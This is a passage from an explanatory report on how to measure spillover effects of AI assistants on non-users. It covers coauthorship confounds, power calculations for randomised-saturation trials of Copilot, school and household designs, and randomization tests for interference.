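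Coauthorship also makes it unclear who received the treatment. Because coauthors share a title and abstract, a researcher can count as an AI-assisted writer when it was a coauthor who ran the draft through a chatbot. Classifying researchers only by their single-author papers lowered the 2025 estimate to 52%. That estimate includes only people who published alone both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the drop may partly reflect a different group of researchers.

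### What a saturation trial would take

None of these studies both randomised how many members of a group had access and measured each member's own outcome, as the French job-counselling trial did. A search for a randomised-saturation trial of an AI assistant found only methods papers and trials of other programmes. The healthcare experiment *Directional AI Advice*, described earlier, did compare control patients with an unexposed group, but its patients were connected only through a shared doctor, and most of them presumably never met.

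The Copilot trial had enough people and licences for such a design. If its participants had formed 892 complete teams of eight, the firms could have licensed everyone in a third of the teams, half of the members in another third, and nobody in the rest, using the same number of licences as the actual lottery. With a correlation of 0.2 between teammates, this design would have had an 80% chance of detecting a spillover on non-users of 0.14 standard deviations. That is about 0.9 hours a week, since workers' average email time has a standard deviation of 6.8 hours. If email time before the trial correlates at 0.8 with email time during it, adjusting for it would lower the detectable spillover to about 0.6 hours, nearly half of what a person's own licence saves.

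So even a trial of more than 7,000 people would miss a small spillover on email. It would be much better at testing Dillon and colleagues' explanation for the unchanged meetings, because about 300 teams would have Copilot for every member. If meetings get shorter only when everyone in them has the tool, the effect would appear in those teams. The practical obstacle is that firms would have to enter whole teams, whereas some firms in the actual trial picked participants from many parts of the company.

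A trial with only a few large groups would be much less able to detect spillover. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) reanalyzes a trial in Malawi in which a lottery set the share of schoolgirls offered cash transfers in each area, with nine areas at each saturation level. The analysis found no significant spillover on the girls' outcomes. Suppose a trial of the language assistant had nine large schools at each saturation level, and pupils' scores within a school had a correlation of 0.2. The trial could reliably detect only a spillover of about 9 points or more, however many pupils the researchers tested. Detecting the 6-point spillover in the household example would take at least 20 schools per level.

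Households are easier to study because there are many of them. A trial could give zero, one or two licences to each couple by lottery and test both partners without the assistant. With a correlation of 0.2 between partners, about 80 couples per group would be enough to detect the 6-point spillover on non-users. Detecting the 2-point spillover on users would take about 700 per group. These estimates assume that every licence holder uses the assistant. If only half do, the partner's average gain falls from 6 points to 3, and the trial needs about 310 couples per group instead of 80.

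*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides tests that work with any of these designs. One checks whether the data are compatible with no spillover on anybody. Another checks a limit chosen in advance, for example that a colleague's access changes nobody's score by more than 2 points. A company could use it to judge whether it can ignore spillover. A third tests whether non-users do at least as well at higher saturations as at lower ones. Rejecting that hypothesis would be evidence that some non-users lose when others get the assistant, so this test makes the most sense to run first where people compete for jobs, grants or journal space.
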